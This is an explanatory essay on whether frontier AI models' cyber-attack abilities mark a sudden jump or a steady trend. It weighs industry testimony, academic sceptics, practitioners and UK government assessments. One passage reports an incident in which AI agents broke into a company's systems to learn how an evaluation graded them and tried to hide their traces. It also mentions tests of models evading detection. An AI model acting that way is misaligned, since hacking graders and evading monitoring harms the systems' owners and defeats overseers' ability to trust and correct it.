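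Horne and Haigh can both be right, because Horne was describing the kind of attack and Haigh was describing how capable the attacker's tools had become. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a new patch into a working exploit, and a hospital installs every patch on day 30. The hospital is safe from exploits built this way. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, they have 29 days to break in after every patch, using the same kind of flaw as before. This is why the NCSC's December advice to patch internet-facing systems within hours, rather than days, makes sense.

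Lower costs can have a similar effect. Suppose a break-in at a small firm earns an attacker $3,000 and one attempt in ten succeeds. An attempt is then worth $300 on average, so the attacker would not spend $2,000 of a skilled person's time on it, but might spend $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. The firm would then be a target even though its weaknesses and the methods of attack had not changed.

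Horne's account fits unpatched and outdated systems better than zero-days, because people can't tolerate a flaw they don't know about. AISI had planted no weakness in Zero Energy, and Astra has found zero-days in real software. Attackers with such a model could therefore do more than exploit neglected systems, although the NCSC had not seen them do so in the autumn's attacks.

### The industry's case for a steady trend

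Meserole (2026), the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, argued in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, that the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed a "longstanding trendline" and were not an unexpected jump. The Forum is a non-profit that receives funding from AI companies, and its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

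In the testimony, Meserole nonetheless calls the threat real and describes groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea using AI agents at every stage of their operations. Meserole argues that policymakers could have seen these abilities coming and should expect more of them, because a government that treats each new model as a surprise will prepare too late for the next one.

The testimony's main figures come from the coding test SWE-bench Verified. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93% in April. Meserole considered the forecast largely right and the Mythos score only slightly above it.

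The same numbers can support the opposite conclusion. A forecast of 87% lies between the scores of the models just before the supposed jump and the score of the model just after it, so it would look about right whether or not there was a jump. The difference between those scores is large on the odds scale that METR and Epoch AI use for their trends. The odds of solving a problem rose about 2.7-fold in roughly a year, as the score went from 60% to 80%, and then another 3.3-fold within a few months, as it reached 93%.

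But SWE-bench Verified is too flawed to settle the matter. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 16% of the problems, so Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the faulty ones to reach 93%. It may have memorized some of the published fixes during training. The test also measures ordinary programming, so a model could improve unusually fast at security without a matching rise in its score.

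Meserole's other evidence is more relevant. In summer 2024, an AI agent found and repaired a flaw in the widely used database SQLite during a US government competition. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used the leading models of spring 2025 to find 15 zero-days in open-source projects. In summer 2025, Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found about 20. The teams searched different code with different amounts of effort, so their counts don't form a reliable trend. But they show that AI had been finding real flaws for nearly two years before Mythos Preview, which is consistent with AISLE's objection to Anthropic's claims.

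They provide much less evidence about exploits, where Anthropic had reported its step change. Meserole did not discuss the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on Anthropic's Firefox test. The testimony does mention that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used security test that is now saturated.

AISI's timed security tasks had already provided public evidence against a simple trend by May. Results since June, especially those on Zero Energy, have not strengthened Meserole's argument about security. The testimony fits better with software scores, which have risen quickly without a clear break, and with open-weight models, which have trailed closed ones by a fairly constant gap.

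RUSI, a British defence research institute, argued for a position between the two. It warned against treating Mythos as an isolated breakthrough, because OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and the Chinese security company 360 had reported progress with a similar system. On this view, a new class of ability had appeared and would probably spread. This view is compatible with a jump in ability if several developers make it at about the same time.

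The Forum's funding is a reason for caution. If AI abilities are foreseeable, governments have less reason to impose emergency rules on the companies that fund the Forum. In the testimony, Meserole recommended strengthening existing channels between companies and government instead of building new institutions, but deliberately avoided advocating particular laws. The members' interests differ, however. Anthropic, which sells the model in question, had itself described a step change. The figures should be judged on their merits, and they are much stronger evidence of gradual progress in finding flaws than in exploiting them.

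### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known proponents of a more sceptical view. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species whose abilities would transform society by themselves.

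Their economic argument is that organisations change slowly. A company has to build products around a new model, reorganise people's work and satisfy regulators before it gets much benefit. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expected human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's abilities do (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). Anthropic's experience is consistent with this, since its code output has grown far more than its pace of research.

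In May, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that a criminal can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything. Their argument about security therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tool.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to other software and checks for crashes. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person can match, and anyone can download one. But defenders could use them too, often with better access to the systems being tested, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models, which build on decades of such tools, should require extraordinary measures when fuzzers did not.

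Sceptics acknowledge that earlier transitions caused harm. Early internet worms did billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers took major shopping sites offline. Sceptics also expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. In biology, they would focus on later obstacles to an attack, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

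The comparison with fuzzers works well for finding flaws but less well for exploiting them. A fuzzer typically reports a crash, and a person then has to work out whether an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview could do that work and write the exploit. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, the security researcher lcamtuf also rejected the view that language models are "the same as fuzzing" and described a fundamental shift in the tools. Defenders can use these models too, but past experience with fuzzers is weaker evidence that they will keep up.

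By September, the sceptics Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had admitted, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity and had paid too little attention to how uneven its abilities are across fields. They now thought it plausible that AI agents would upset the balance between attack and defence, and considered the evidence strong enough to justify urgent action.

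They kept their "continuity hypothesis", which holds that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while it is still fairly harmless. During the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the company's systems to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The agents hid their traces poorly, and even this relatively small harm provoked a fierce public reaction. Irregular's tests also support the hypothesis, because GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection. The Medicare breach is at least a partial counterexample, because the Australian government did not learn of it for about three months.

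Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance because AI begins to improve itself recursively. Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research is therefore relevant, although a doubled pace of progress need not be a discontinuity.

The sceptics apply similar caution to software. In May, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. On their blog, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Students often build simple operating systems, so the agents could have copied public code or relied on memorised patterns. The researchers still accepted the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work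 for very long periods without getting stuck.

### A practitioner's objection

Network defenders often argue more bluntly that a model writing more exploits may change little if attackers were never short of them. The security company TrustedSec writes in *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* that attackers still make money from the same weaknesses that defenders left unfixed last quarter. It adds that cheap exploitation is not new. Free hacking software once came with working browser exploits, and criminals could rent Blackhole, a ready-made kit for attacking browsers, for little money.

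The NCSC's account of the autumn's attacks supports TrustedSec's objection, because the attackers used only familiar weaknesses. But a rented kit is of limited use against someone who has installed the available patches, while a model that can find and exploit a zero-day could threaten even a careful organisation. The objection is therefore stronger for ordinary crime than for well-defended targets that a determined attacker wants to reach.

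Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects to the way people talk about the threat. In October, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. Lawson compares this to thirty years of predictions of cyber doom, in which the media treated serious people's worries as evidence. The criticism is fair for a warning like the Five Eyes statement, which gives no data, but it is weak against Zero Energy or the Firefox test, where the evidence is what the models did.

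### What the disagreement is really about

Much of the dispute comes from the use of different baselines. Meserole compared the spring models with a forecast from early 2025, AISI compared them with a growth rate it had estimated in February, and the NCSC is telling organisations to compare the present danger with the risks they accepted in 2025. TrustedSec's baseline is the insecure early internet. Mythos Preview can look ordinary against one baseline and extraordinary against another, even if everyone has the facts right.

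Forecasters also revise their baselines. AISI had only recently shortened its estimate of the cyber doubling time when two models exceeded the trend implied by the new estimate. Anyone who revises the trend after each surprise can keep describing progress as on trend, so a claim of continuity is informative only if the forecast was made before the results. Meserole's SWE-bench example meets that condition, but the collection of past discoveries does not.

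People's expectations shift in much the same way. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that new abilities attract brief attention and are soon taken for granted, which makes growth harder to judge. They cited a test in which the best models' success rate at reproducing known software flaws rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. Few people outside the field had that rise in mind when Mythos Preview appeared, so some of their surprise was due to inattention.

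There is also disagreement about whether a finished attack or average progress is the better measure. The NCSC relied on completed attacks on Zero Energy, while Meserole relied mostly on average scores and cumulative discoveries. Averages did give some warning. In March, the NCSC itself had published figures showing that the best models completed more than half of a simulated attack. A completed attack was foreseeable from those figures, but a company could not have used them to predict whether it would happen in April or a year later. If the company needs a year to replace an old system, the timing matters as much as the direction of the trend.

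The hardest disagreement is over how well defenders can cope, and NCSC officials emphasise different sides of it. In its annual review, the agency expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own their systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, though they will have to invest to realise this advantage. In September, Martin reported a more pessimistic argument by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, that an attacking agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works and loses little when one fails. A defending agent often cannot tell whether it has succeeded, and one bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the company it is protecting. A person therefore has to approve many defensive actions, which slows the defence.

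The two positions are compatible if Chismon is describing the present and the review describes a future that defenders still have to build. The British government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, but Chismon warned organisations not to wait for such systems.

It may also be a mistake to judge by the average defender. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argued that people debating AI and security overlook "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software and have too few security staff. The repair record shows a similar divide between large companies and volunteer projects. Kapoor and Narayanan may be right that software as a whole will become safer, but attacks may still do serious harm to a rural hospital for several years. Whether society has absorbed the change in that case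 depends on how much weight one gives to such organizations.

### The consequences for releases, pauses and government action

The case for holding a model back while defenders prepare is stronger if a dangerous ability has arrived suddenly. Anthropic gave this reason for restricting Mythos Preview, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos reveals a growing security gap*. Critics described in LSU's *Shaking Pandora’s Box* replied that a short list of approved users leaves most defenders without the tool. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can gain a few months at most, and that governments should use that time to help under-defended institutions. A company that pauses development loses more if its competitors carry on. That is why Anthropic gave up its pause commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, whereas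 OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August because its framework required it to. OpenAI's decision depended on a capability threshold, so it would have been the same if Astra had been exactly on trend.

A claim of sudden change can also make emergency powers easier to justify, while a foreseeable trend leaves more time for ordinary legislation. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, cautions that the word "cybersecurity"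 can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. Axios reported in August that the framework officials had shown to selected companies still did not define what level of national risk would lead the government to act.
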